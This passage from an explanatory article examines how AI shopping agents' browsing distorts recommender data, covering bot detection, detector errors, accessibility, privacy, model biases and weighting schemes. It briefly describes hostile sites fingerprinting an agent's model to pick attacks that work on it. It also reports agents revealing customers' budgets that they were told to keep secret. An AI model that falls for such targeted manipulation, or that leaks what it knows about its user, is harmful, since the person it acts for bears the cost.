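Wang and colleagues then compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free tools for controlling AI bots. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but Cloudflare stopped only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognized Manus because Manus identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of the companies behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT agent, but those agents still finished their tasks.

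The comparison favors FP-Agent because it had trained on the same seven agents. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target crawlers and other known bots, and the study did not test Cloudflare's paid bot management. A shop can still conclude that turning on a free "block AI bots" setting won't keep agents like Ruth's out of its data.

### Akamai's work on short visits

FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity before its combined score leveled off, and many visits are shorter than that. Akamai, which sells bot detection, has tried to learn more from a few pointer events. Its researchers trained a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, to relate the events to one another like words in a sentence. The order of a few events and the pauses between them can reveal more than a single click.

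In Akamai's data, an agent's pointer typically appeared at one point, went directly to another and clicked. Pointer events were often two to three seconds apart, which Akamai attributes to the agent's "thinking" between actions. The people its model mistook for agents had typically opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai calls the confusion "structurally reasonable" and expects that adding timing data and richer training would reduce it.

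This is a vendor's account of its own method, so outside testing would make it more convincing. The mistakes are believable, though. A shopper who knows exactly which tent she wants leaves a short, direct record, which may be a better guide to her taste than an hour of idle browsing.

### Why most flagged visitors can be human

Even a good detector can flag more people than agents when agents are rare. Suppose a shop has 100,000 sessions, 2% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agent sessions and wrongly flags 3% of the human ones. It would flag 1,900 agent sessions and 2,940 human sessions.

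| | Agent sessions | Human sessions | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Flagged | 1,900 | 2,940 | 39% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 95,060 | 0.1% |

If the shop blocks everyone the detector flags, it turns away 2,940 people to stop 1,900 agents. If it instead leaves the flagged sessions out of its recommender's training data, those people can still shop, and the agents' share of the remaining sessions falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The shop loses 3% of its human data, which is probably acceptable. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for filtering training data but not for blocking visitors.

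Blocking needs a much lower error rate. For 95% of flagged sessions to come from agents, the detector could wrongly flag only about 100 of the 98,000 human sessions, or 0.1%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, a tester would need to run the detector on around 3,000 independent human sessions without one false flag. FP-Agent's test had only 109 or so.

Error rates in practice may also be higher than 3%. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% caused by detection errors on real traffic. With a 7% error rate, the shop in the example would flag 6,860 people, and agents would account for only 22% of its flagged sessions.

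A shop should also count actions, not just sessions, because agents can do far more per visit than people. If each agent session had 40 page views and each human session had 5, agents would account for 14% of all views before filtering and 0.8% afterward. The filter still helps a lot, but each of the 100 agent sessions it misses would add as many views as eight human sessions.

### Who gets misclassified

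The detector's mistakes fall on people who behave unusually. If the mistakes were random, losing 3% of human sessions would do little harm. Many blind people use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, and navigate by keyboard, so their visits may include no pointer movement. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, much as an agent does when it pastes text. Some agents also read a page through its accessibility tree, the structured description of buttons and labels that screen readers use.

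The studies above don't give separate error rates for people who use assistive technology, so they don't show how large the problem is. An overall average could easily hide it. Suppose that 980 of the shop's 98,000 human sessions come from screen reader users, and that the detector wrongly flags 60% of those sessions (588) and 2.4% of the rest. The overall rate is still 3%, but the recommender has lost most of its evidence about what screen reader users like. Its suggestions for them would get worse, while the shop's average accuracy would barely change.

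A shop that wants to block agents might show flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of turning them away. This is less harsh than a refusal, but people flagged by mistake still have to do extra work, and some agents can solve the puzzle. Fayolle and colleagues warn that a series of CAPTCHAs can make a site much less usable. They also cite research that raises accessibility and privacy concerns about newer CAPTCHAs, which judge visitors by their behavior without showing a puzzle.

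When filtering data, the shop can avoid some of this harm by keeping the detector's score instead of a yes-or-no answer. It can then leave doubtful sessions as "unknown" in the actor field, and an analyst can check whether the filter removes too many visits of a certain kind, such as those made entirely by keyboard. A high score is evidence that software was acting, but it doesn't show who directed the software or why.

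### What detection costs in privacy

To find the 2,000 agent sessions in the example, the shop has to record pointer movements and typing rhythms in the 98,000 human sessions too. These records can identify people. Kang and colleagues describe research by Crichton and colleagues, who tracked the browsing of more than 150,000 users over two years. Within 60 seconds of starting a new session, a user lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity. Even if a shop collected such data only to find bots, it could use the data to recognize customers who have logged out or cleared their cookies.

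Much of this risk is avoidable. For example, FP-Agent's typing features require the time between keystrokes but not the letters typed. A script could calculate the averages in the visitor's browser, send only those to the shop and discard the rest. But the shop then couldn't apply a better detector to old visits if the new version required details that weren't kept. Keeping raw records for a short, fixed period would be a compromise.

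Detection can also put the agent's user at risk. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the actions and timing of agents built on 14 models. A classifier could often identify the model behind a visit, with F1 scores of up to 96% for individual models. A hostile site could then choose an attack known to work on that model, or show it misleading content that other visitors never see. A shop that only wants clean data has no reason to identify the model or store a guess about it.

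### How detectors age

A detector is trained on agents as they are at one moment, and agents change quickly. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month study. OpenAI has since retired two of the seven agents in FP-Agent. HUMAN Security reported that Comet, Claude and Atlas made about 85% of the agent traffic it saw in June 2026. By October, most of the agent traffic it saw came from Meta's newly launched Muse, so most of it would have been new to a detector trained on June's three leading agents.

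The shop's detector might still have recognized Muse as software if Muse behaves like other agents, but the evidence on unfamiliar agents is not encouraging. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier to name the model behind an agent, and it did little better than chance when they changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. Training on both harnesses brought the F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. In a second test, a classifier usually did better than chance at recognizing that a model was new to it, but not reliably. Both tests involved telling models apart, which is harder than telling agents from people, so a shop's detector would probably decline more slowly than these results suggest.

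Even a large decline in the share of agents detected would be easy to miss. If the detector in the example caught only 60% of agents instead of 95%, the shop would flag 1,200 agent sessions instead of 1,900. Agent traffic would appear to have fallen by more than a third, but the number of agent sessions left in the shop's training data would have risen from 100 to 800.

The shop can check for this by sending current agents through its own site every month, including agents released since the detector was last trained, and counting how many the detector catches. To measure false flags, it also needs sessions from known humans, such as paid volunteers, some of whom should use screen readers or dictation. The shop can then use the sessions from both groups to help train the next version. The detector's own labels are a poor substitute, because every agent it missed would be labeled as a person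 in the new training data.

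## What an agent's action says about the person behind it

Suppose the shop's detector worked, and the shop knows that an agent opened the forty tent pages on Ruth's account. It still can't tell what those views mean. The agent might have carried out an exact order, such as "open the page for tent 19", which reflects Ruth's request, though not necessarily her taste. It might have had a vague order and filled the gaps with its model's habits, such as always picking high ratings, in which case those choices reflect the model. Or it might have opened whatever the shop put at the top of the page, in which case the views partly reflect the shop's own layout.

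### How far one click should move an estimate

The recommender has to estimate how likely Ruth is to like camping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the shop's customers do. When people browse for themselves, campers click on 30% of the tents they see and everyone else clicks on 3%. Campers are ten times as likely to click, so a click multiplies the odds that the customer is a camper by 10. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 2.5, so after one click the chance that Ruth likes camping is 2.5/(1 + 2.5), or about 71%.

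Suppose that campers' agents click on 12% of the tents they see and other people's agents click on 10%. These rates could arise if errands for colleagues, high ratings and prominent positions on the page account for 10 percentage points in both groups, and campers' own trips add 2. The ratio is 1.2, so a click raises the odds that the person is a camper from 0.25 to 0.3, and the estimated probability from 20% to 23%.

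The shop often won't be sure whether a person or an agent is browsing. If there is a 40% chance that it's an agent, the shop can use a weighted average of the click rates for people and agents. A camper's account then produces a click 22.8% of the time (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.12), and anyone else's account does so 5.8% of the time (0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10).

| Who is browsing | Camper's account clicks | Other account clicks | Ratio | Chance that the customer likes camping |
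|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| Unknown, 40% chance of an agent | 22.8% | 5.8% | 3.9 | 50% |
| An agent | 12% | 10% | 1.2 | 23% |

All forty views came from one request, so they aren't independent evidence that Ruth likes camping. If the shop treated them as independent, it would multiply the odds by 1.2 forty times, or by about 1,470 in total, and become 99.7% sure that she does. If the log included an errand number, the shop could count the forty views as one and stay near 23%.

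The 1.2 is the hard number to get. A shop could estimate it by comparing agents' clicks for customers whose tastes it already knows, for example from years of purchases made before they used an agent. None of the studies below measured it, but they show how strongly a model's habits and a page's layout can affect an agent's choice. Both effects push the ratio toward 1.

### Model habits and page layout

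In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had three models shop on a mock page with two rows of four products, and randomly varied where each product appeared and which badges it had. The table applies their estimates of these effects to a product that each model picks 4.5% of the time when it appears in the bottom right corner.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
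|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 29% | 5% |
| Top row, second | 22% | 12% | 3% |
| Top row, third | 20% | 12% | 7% |
| Top row, fourth | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Two customers could send the same request through different assistants and end up with different tents only because the assistants favor different positions on the page. A recommender would record this as a difference in taste. The shop's usual correction for position wouldn't remove the error, because it is based on how people look down a page, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ even from each other in the position they favor.

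An "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a real site, the platform awards such badges. If it then counts the agents' purchases as evidence of what customers like, it is partly learning from its own decision to award the badge, and retraining on those purchases can repeat the effect.

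Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list like one an agent might receive through a programming interface. However, Allouah and colleagues found that agents had improved over time at simple tasks with one clearly best product. An agent's purchase is therefore easier to interpret when the person's instructions left the agent little to decide.

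The bias can also look like a customer's price sensitivity. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added a sales phrase to one, and raised its price until the model chose it half the time. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. In a control test with two identical products and no sales phrase, GPT-4o chose the one that cost 10% more 1% of the time, while Amazon's small Nova Micro model chose it 44% of the time. A shop that estimated price sensitivity from these purchases would conclude that Nova Micro's users didn't mind paying extra.

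The same phrase could also have opposite effects on different models. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials, and Claude Sonnet chose it in 19%.

Buecheler and colleagues warn in particular about the order of options. GPT-4o took the first of two products in 56% of trials overall, and in about 65% when little else separated them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, took the first in about 97%. An experimenter who shuffles the order may miss this, because an agent that always takes the first product will choose each product half the time and seem indifferent. A shop doesn't shuffle its page for every visit, so its top product would look popular.

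People also respond to order, ratings and sales phrases, but apparently much less than models do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same pairs of products. The numbers below are percentage points added to the chance of choosing a product.

| | People | Largest effect in any model |
|---|---|---|
| Seen first | +4 | +89 (GPT-4.1 Nano) |
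| Higher rating | +5 | +81 (o4-mini) |
| Lower price | +9 | +34 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Sales phrase or offer | +10 | +37 (Claude Sonnet 4) |

These are the most extreme models, and some others barely reacted to one or more of the cues. The human figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 people, and only the effect of sales phrases and offers was statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, if the rating almost determines an agent's choice, the customer's taste can explain little of it.

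All three studies gave the agent little or no information about its user in their main tests, so their results show the models' own tendencies at their strongest. Most of the models are from 2025 or earlier. A shop shouldn't reuse these numbers in its own system. It should take its own measurements and repeat them, because Allouah and colleagues found that a model update could drastically change which products agents bought.

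### When a correct choice hides the reason

An unbiased agent can still leave an uninformative log. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, imagines two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. At current prices this hotel is best for both, so both agents have chosen correctly. But the two bookings look identical, so they don't help the hotel decide between soundproofing and better transport links.

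Gupta's mathematics shows when more data would help. Let **p** be the share of customers in each group, and let the matrix *A* record how often each group's agents take each logged action. The actions then appear in the log with frequencies **q** = *A***p**. The company wants to know the average value of a change, **d** · **p**, where **d** lists the change's value to each group.

In one of Gupta's examples, both groups' agents take the first of two actions 80% of the time and the second 20%. In the hotel example, suppose choosing soundproofing over transport is worth 0.5 to guests who want quiet and −0.3 to guests who want to be near the meeting. The average is then 0.5 if all the guests want quiet and −0.3 if they all want to be near the meeting. The log shows the same 80:20 split either way, so the hotel couldn't work out which to build even with a million more bookings.

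The hotel can answer the question from its log, whatever the mix of guests, only if it can score each logged action so that each group's average score equals the value of the change to that group. It can't do that here, because the groups act identically and so have the same average score, even though the change is worth different amounts to them. It could if the log also recorded something that separates the groups, such as a search filter for quiet rooms.

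Human guests can leave the same ambiguity, as Gupta acknowledges. But a person who cares about noise may read reviews that mention it before booking, and the hotel's site can log that. An agent that can get the information elsewhere may not need to visit those pages.

Gupta then tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, on 4,800 made-up choices about travel, cloud services and office software. Mini chose the best option 73% of the time and Nano 56%. In 18 checks for each model, the log never showed which of two product improvements its users would value more. The log of a program that always made the best choice didn't show this either, so greater skill at the task wasn't enough.

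A follow-up recorded the user's most important preference along with the agent's actions. This settled three of nine comparisons for each model, while the actions alone settled none. A simple program that copied the preference from the request settled seven. The models had reported every preference correctly, but the analysis had to allow for possible errors.

The preferences were invented, and Gupta used deliberately cautious statistics. Some comparisons may have stayed unresolved because there was too little data, not because the log lacked the answer. Keeping the customer's own words is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort.

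### Why private instructions matter

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no amount of analysis can recover what lay behind a single action. It uses the example of Moltbook, a social site much like Reddit that opened in January 2026, where only AI agents can post and vote. People configure the agents privately and can read what they write.

The argument is that when an agent writes a post on its own initiative, its owner could have ordered an identical one by specifying the topic, style and approximate time. An outsider can see the text, timing, votes and replies, but not the instructions, so they can't tell from the post alone whether the agent acted on its own or followed an order. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation, but an outsider who can't tell these extremes apart can't make finer distinctions either. The same reasoning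 applies to a shop, where Ruth's agent could have opened tent 19 because she named it or because it came first on the page.

This result shows only that a hidden instruction could have produced any action, not that one probably did. Hardly anyone tells an agent to open forty tents in exactly the order the shop lists them. If the shop knew how often people gave such instructions, it could calculate a likelihood ratio and update its estimate as before. It can't learn that frequency from the clicks, so it needs outside information, such as a sample of customers who agree to share their instructions.

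Zerhoudi and colleagues themselves describe exceptions. If an agent reacts to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted on its own, although a slow reaction doesn't show whether it did. This exception may help a shop less than a social site, because shoppers can give instructions in advance, such as "buy it if the price drops below $150". A platform could also resolve part of the uncertainty by making operators disclose their instructions. And groups of agents can differ measurably even when nobody can explain an individual post.

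To test that last point, the researchers scored agents on five account signals, including a verified email address, a linked owner and votes received, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The top group's posts received 1.6 times as many upvotes, and its agents took part in twice as many communities.

They then trained a click model, which corrects for an item's position, on the agents' upvotes. Its predictions got worse as they replaced data from the top group with data from the bottom group. Its AUC had fallen from 0.640 to 0.586 by the time the bottom group supplied half the data.

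AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a random upvoted item higher than a random item that wasn't upvoted. Suppose a model gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two upvoted posts, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three others. Pairing each upvoted post with each of the others makes six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5. On Moltbook, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly fell from 64% to about 59%. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a drop of 8.5%, but the model also lost almost 40% of its advantage over guessing.

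The result supports sorting agents by quality before learning from them, but it doesn't show how much agents would damage a recommender built for people. The data cover the site's first twelve days, and every user was an agent, so the test mixed better agents with worse ones rather than with humans. It also didn't compare agents that acted on their own with agents that followed orders, so it didn't test the main argument.

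### Looking for stable tastes on Moltbook

A recommender needs its users to have preferences that last long enough to learn. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, looked for such preferences in ten weeks of Moltbook data. They trained nine recommenders on the first nine weeks and tested how well each predicted which forums an agent would post or comment in for the first time during the tenth. The scores below are recall at 10, the share of an agent's new forums that appeared in the recommender's top ten, averaged over agents. In the last column, activity that had earned upvotes counted for more.

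| Recommender | What it uses | Recall at 10 | With vote weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Forums that tend to share members | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| LightGCN | Links between agents and forums | 2.4% | not tested |
| TopPopular | The most active forums overall | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| SASRec | The order of an agent's recent activity | 2.3% | not tested |
| BPR-MF | A learned profile of each agent | 1.5% | 1.6% |
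| UserKNN | Agents with similar histories | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| HybridMF | A learned profile plus the text of posts | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| ContentBased | Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.6% | not tested |
| Random | Nothing | 0.0% | not tested |

The top four methods were statistically tied. TopPopular, which gives everyone the same list minus the forums they have already joined, did as well as any method that used the agent's history. The methods that Li and colleagues classify as modeling each user did worse, even with longer histories. Among agents with at least 100 recorded actions, BPR-MF scored 0.2% and ItemKNN 0.8%. The agents' written descriptions, such as a stated interest in crypto, were almost useless for predicting where they would post.

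Recommenders for people usually get worse as their training data ages, because tastes change. Li and colleagues trained eight of the methods on four weeks of data and tested them after gaps of one to four weeks, and none got steadily worse. This would make sense if the agents had no tastes to change, but four weeks is a short time, and the number of agents that qualified for the test fell from 4,677 to 1,895 as the gap grew.

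Weighting by votes more than doubled the scores of ItemKNN and TopPopular but barely changed those of BPR-MF. Votes probably helped separate forums with real activity from those full of noise, which improved the overall picture of the site but revealed little about any one agent.

The researchers suggest that many agents share the same few underlying models and that few owners specify what their agents should read. They couldn't check this, since they didn't have the agents' models or configuration files. Moltbook also doesn't record which posts an agent saw and ignored. The test excluded forums an agent had already joined. An agent that returned to a camping forum every day would have a clear and lasting preference, but predicting it wouldn't count in the test.

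The line between personal and general methods is also blurry. LightGCN, which tied for first place, learns a profile of each agent, and ItemKNN starts from the forums an agent has already joined. Low scores aren't unique to agents. LightGCN's recall at 20 was 3.2% on Moltbook, and Li and colleagues note that its original study reported 3.3% on Amazon book data. The safest conclusion is that an agent's history added little to knowing which forums were popular, at least when predicting new forums.

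This may not apply to shops, because an agent on Moltbook often has no particular job to do, while Ruth's agent had an errand. But it suggests that when a company tests a recommender on mixed data, agents it hasn't identified could lower the measured accuracy of personalization, and the company might drop a model that works well for people.

### When an explicit goal is better evidence

An agent with clear instructions could provide better evidence than a person's clicks do. Sun makes this argument by adding a goal to the usual definition of a recommendation task:

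⟨*e*, *t*, *g*, ((*U* ∪ *A*) × *I*), *s*(*I*, *g*)⟩ → *R*

Here *e* is the person or agent making the request, *t* is the time, and *g* is the goal. The next term is the mixed log up to time *t*. The function *s* selects the available items that fit the goal, and *R* is the ranked list returned. A person's *g* is often vague or hidden, while an agent can state *g* directly, so it is, in Sun's words, "not a behavioral trace to be decoded".

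This could reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose Ruth's agent had told the shop she wanted a tent for her own trip in June, and campers' agents were 50 times as likely as other people's agents to make such a request. The shop's estimate would rise from 20% to 93%, well above the 71% for a human click. If the agent had said the tent was for a colleague, the shop could have left its estimate at 20%.

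Cherep and colleagues added one sentence about the user to the agent's instructions, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The stated preference dominated the agent's choices. When the sentence described someone who didn't trust experts, the effect of expert endorsements almost disappeared. Instructions can therefore override a model's default behavior. However, the agents treated preferences more as all-or-nothing than as matters of degree, so someone who slightly prefers cheaper products could leave the same log as someone who can't afford anything else.

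An agent can even reveal something that was never in its instructions. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI buyer discussed headphones with an AI seller. In some conversations, the buyer had no budget, only a description of its customer, such as a consultant who flies often. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. For every extra dollar in the budget the researchers had in mind, the estimate rose by $1.00 on average. When the buyer instead had an exact budget and an order to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only $0.21. Removing details such as the customer's job from the transcripts hardly mattered, which suggests the information came from how the agent shopped.

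This is good evidence that an agent can pass on what it knows about its user. But the researchers wrote the descriptions to match particular budgets, and no real customers took part. A conversation also contains much more information than forty page views. Customers may not welcome this accuracy, since a seller who knows the most they would pay can charge it.

How much an agent's action reveals about the person should also depend on the task. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman et al., 2026) proposes a "delegation spectrum" from decisions an agent can make alone to those a person should make. A task's place on it depends on whether the person can state the preference in advance, whether a machine can check the result, and how serious or reversible a mistake would be.

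| Request | Can state preference | Can check result | Stakes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop round trip under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Choose a family health insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Prepare a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Find a birthday gift for a sister | Low | Low | Medium | Low |

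When an agent reorders the usual paper, the purchase closely follows the request, but its choice of a birthday gift probably depends more on the model and the page. The spectrum is a proposal without data, though, and its ratings don't always follow its own rule. Insurance should get less delegation than the briefing, because the only difference between them is that insurance has higher stakes, but it is rated as getting more.

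The spectrum also describes how well an agent can do a task, not how much the task reveals about the person. Reordering paper shows that someone needs paper. Ruth's errand was easy to specify but had nothing to do with her taste.

The case for explicit goals also assumes that people can state what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with 267 people. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's choices and another received the instructions, and both predicted how the person would choose in 13 new pairs. The predictions were right 74% of the time with the choices and 71% with the instructions. As few as two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

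The gap is small, and a tent's size and price are easier to describe than an attitude to risk. About a quarter of the participants communicated better through instructions. But when participants had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they did little better than chance at picking the more accurate one. The study compared instructions with choices people made themselves, and a shop loses that kind of evidence when an agent takes over.

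Even an explicit goal may not be entirely the person's own. In one of Sun's examples, someone wants a light laptop with a long battery life, and the agent turns this into a request for a laptop under 1.2 kg, with at least 16 hours of battery life, from one of three brands. If the person never mentioned those limits, the shop would record the model's tendencies as the customer's request. Sun suggests that agents should ask about unclear goals and let people correct them before contacting a shop. The log could also mark which parts of a goal the person stated and which the agent added.

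## Choosing which actions a recommender may learn from

A shop that knows which views came from agents, and roughly how little they reveal, still has to decide which logged actions its recommender trains on. It can leave agents' actions out, give them less weight, or train a separate model on them. It can also use them only for the errand in progress, or wait to see whether the customer keeps what the agent bought. It can combine these options, for example by ignoring agents' page views but learning from their purchases once the return period is over.

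### Leaving agents out

The simplest choice is to drop every action labeled "agent", as Li and colleagues suggest after their study of Moltbook. Ruth would see her teapot again, and Tom would no longer see desk lamps because of her errand. The shop could still let agents in. ContentGrip's *AI agent traffic is forcing marketers to rethink retargeting*, a trade article, recommends deciding access and measurement separately, so that an agent can read a product page without joining the audience for later ads.

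If a recommender learns only from human actions, the customers who delegate most nearly disappear from its data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of customers leave most of their shopping to agents. Of these, 70% prefer light tents to roomy ones, compared with 40% of everyone else, so 46% of all customers prefer light tents. If the delegators take only a tenth as many actions themselves as other customers do, they supply about 2% of the human-only log, and an estimate from that log would put the share who prefer light tents at about 41%.

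The shop could count each of the delegators' own actions ten times. This brings the estimate back to 46%, but makes it noisier, and it doesn't help with customers who have stopped browsing altogether. It also assumes that people delegate the same sorts of purchases they make themselves. Someone who delegates buying printer paper but chooses birthday presents personally would look like they buy only presents.

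A shop could still use the dropped rows to test its recommender. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses AI agents to generate actions that mimic clicks unrelated to preference, as part of a method for removing noise from recommendation data. A shop with labeled agent actions already has real examples of clicks that reveal little about taste, and could check whether its recommender ignores them.

### Giving agents less weight

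A gentler option is to count each agent action as a fraction *w* of a human one. The estimated purchase rate for a product is then

(human purchases + *w* × agent purchases) / (human views + *w* × agent views)

For example, suppose people view tents A and B 1,000 times each and buy A 50 times and B 80 times. Agents view each tent 500 times and buy A 200 times and B 10 times.

| *w* | Tent A | Tent B | Ranked first |
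|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (agents left out) | 5.0% | 8.0% | B |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 7.7% | B |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 6.8% | A |
| 1 (all actions pooled) | 16.7% | 6.0% | A |

The order flips when *w* is about 0.16, where 50 + 200*w* equals 80 + 10*w*. Pooling all the data would show people the tent they buy less often.

To choose *w*, the shop can train the recommender on data from September and October with several values of *w*, then keep the value that best predicts what people bought in November. The test data should come later than the training data, because a model trained on data from after the test period will look more accurate than it would be in use. Sun criticizes recommender research for often ignoring this time order.

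Suppose people buy A 52 times and B 78 times in their next 1,000 views of each. An estimate that left agents out would have been within 0.2 percentage points of both rates, while one with a *w* of 0.1 would have missed A's rate by 1.5 points. For these two tents the best weight is zero or close to it, because a thousand human views is plenty and the agents' behavior is too different to help.

Agent data is more useful for new products. Tent C, for example, has had 20 human views and no human purchases, so the human data alone gives an estimate of 0%. Agents have viewed it 500 times and bought it 35 times, so with a *w* of 0.1, the estimate becomes 3.5/70, or 5%. At that weight, 500 agent views count as 50 human ones, which is about 5% of the evidence on tent A but 71% on tent C. The shop should therefore choose *w* by testing it on many products, including new ones.

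A little statistics gives a starting point. If views are independent, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

*w* = *v*ₕ / (*v*ₐ + *m* × *g*²)

*m* is the number of agent views of the product, and *g* is the typical gap between agents' and people's purchase rates, which the shop can measure on products that agents and people both view often. Each *v* is the variance of a single view's outcome, for humans or for agents, and equals *p*(1 − *p*) for a purchase rate *p*. With both rates near 5%, each *v* is about 0.0475. For 500 agent views, *w* is then about 0.49 if the typical gap is 1 percentage point, 0.1 if it is 3 points, and 0.01 if it is 10 points.

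The formula also shows that a fixed weight overcounts agent views as agent traffic grows. With a gap of 3 points, 500 agent views are worth about 48 human views, and 5,000 are worth only 52. The total can never exceed 53, because more views measure the agents' behavior more precisely but don't make it any more like people's. A shop that kept *w* at 0.1 would count those 5,000 views as 500 human views, so it would do better to cap the total weight of agent views on any product. Real agent views are worth even less, since forty views from one errand aren't independent.

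### Actions of unknown origin

When the shop can't tell whether a person or an agent was acting in a session, it can use the detector's score to weight the actions. If *q* is the chance that an agent was acting, each action gets a weight of (1 − *q*) + *q* × *w*, where *w* is the weight for an action known to be an agent's. An action in a session with a 40% chance of being an agent's would count for 0.64 if *w* is 0.1, and for 0.6 if *w* is 0, which leaves agents out. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the sessions with a score of 40% are agents'. The shop can check this on sessions whose origin it knows.

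The shop should also calculate the ranking at two extremes, treating unknown visitors as all people and then as all agents. Suppose the log holds another 300 views of each tent from unknown visitors, with 45 purchases of A and 12 of B, and the shop leaves out known agents. If the unknown visitors were all people, A would lead by 7.3% to 7.1%. If they were all agents, B would lead by 8% to 5%. Giving their actions a weight of 0.6 puts B ahead by 7.4% to 6.5%, but the ranking clearly depends on who these visitors were. The shop should therefore investigate them before relying on their actions, which it wouldn't need to do if both extremes gave the same order.

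### A separate model for agents

In the example, agents bought A in 40% of their views and B in 2%, while people preferred B. A shop could train a separate model on each group's actions and show B first to people and A first to agents.

The agents' model could learn the software's habits, such as a preference for badges or certain positions, instead of its users' needs. It would also become outdated whenever an update changed those habits. A better target is a product that meets the request and the customer later keeps. Sun argues that a platform should infer a person's less visible preferences from their past behavior as well as the goal, but leaves open how to combine those preferences with the constraints an agent can check.

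That suggests a one-way arrangement. When Ruth's agent shops for her, the shop can use what it has learned from her own purchases to rank the results, but it doesn't feed the agent's clicks back into the model that chooses what appears on her home page.

### Using an action only for the current task

Ruth's forty views are poor evidence of her taste but good evidence of what her agent needs on this errand. If the agent mostly opened two-person tents under $200, the shop can move similar tents up the page until the errand is over. It would store the views under the errand number instead of in Ruth's row and delete them afterward. It must also keep them out of the shared training data, or they would still change Tom's page.

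The main loss is information about repeated errands. An agent that reorders the same printer paper every month reveals a lasting need, so the shop might make an exception for repeat purchases. The shop can also tell when a task ends more reliably from the errand number than from elapsed time, since an agent waiting for a price to fall may return for weeks.

This option works better when the agent states the task. In an explicit channel, the agent would send a structured request, for example for a two-person tent that costs at most $200, weighs under 3 kg and arrives by Friday. The shop could filter its tents by those limits and rank the remaining ones without guessing from clicks. The agent would also tell the shop not to add the search to the customer's profile, so it wouldn't need to mention Ruth's colleague.

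Each constraint still reveals something about the customer. If three independent constraints each fit one customer in ten, together they narrow 100,000 customers to 100. Sun expects platforms to try to infer the user's wider circumstances from an agent's goal, because the agent has drawn on information from other shops that the platform can't see.

An agent can reveal less about Ruth by keeping some constraints to itself. It could ask for all two-person tents, receive sixty, and apply the price limit and the deadline itself. The shop would then send more data than necessary and be less able to help, for example by pointing out a $205 tent that meets every requirement except the price limit.

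### Waiting for the person to confirm

A recommender can also ignore what the agent did and learn from what the person does later, such as keeping, returning or rating the product. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to the agents themselves, with a framework that learns from logged outcomes and from what users say in conversation.

Returning a product is much stronger evidence about whether it suited the customer than keeping it is. Suppose customers keep 98% of the products that suit them and, because returns are a nuisance, 70% of those that don't. Keeping a product then multiplies the odds that it suited the customer by only 1.4, while returning it multiplies the odds that it didn't by 15.

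Even when a customer confirms a purchase by keeping it, the agent has still influenced what they received. If customers returned 80 of the 200 A tents and 1 of the 10 B tents their agents bought, and the shop pooled only the kept purchases with the human ones, A would still lead by 11.3% to 5.9% because agents chose it so much more often. The shop should instead compare the share of agent-bought tents that customers kept, which was 60% for A and 90% for B. That comparison gives some evidence about the tents, although with only ten purchases, B's true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%.

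The shop also has to wait. With a 30-day return period, it learns in late December what customers thought of purchases from November. Each confirmation also needs its own provenance label, because agents can fill in return forms and write reviews too. Even a human confirmation may come from the wrong person. If Ruth's colleague loves the tent, the shop learns nothing about Ruth, so it might ask her whether a purchase was for herself.

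### Measuring results for people and agents separately

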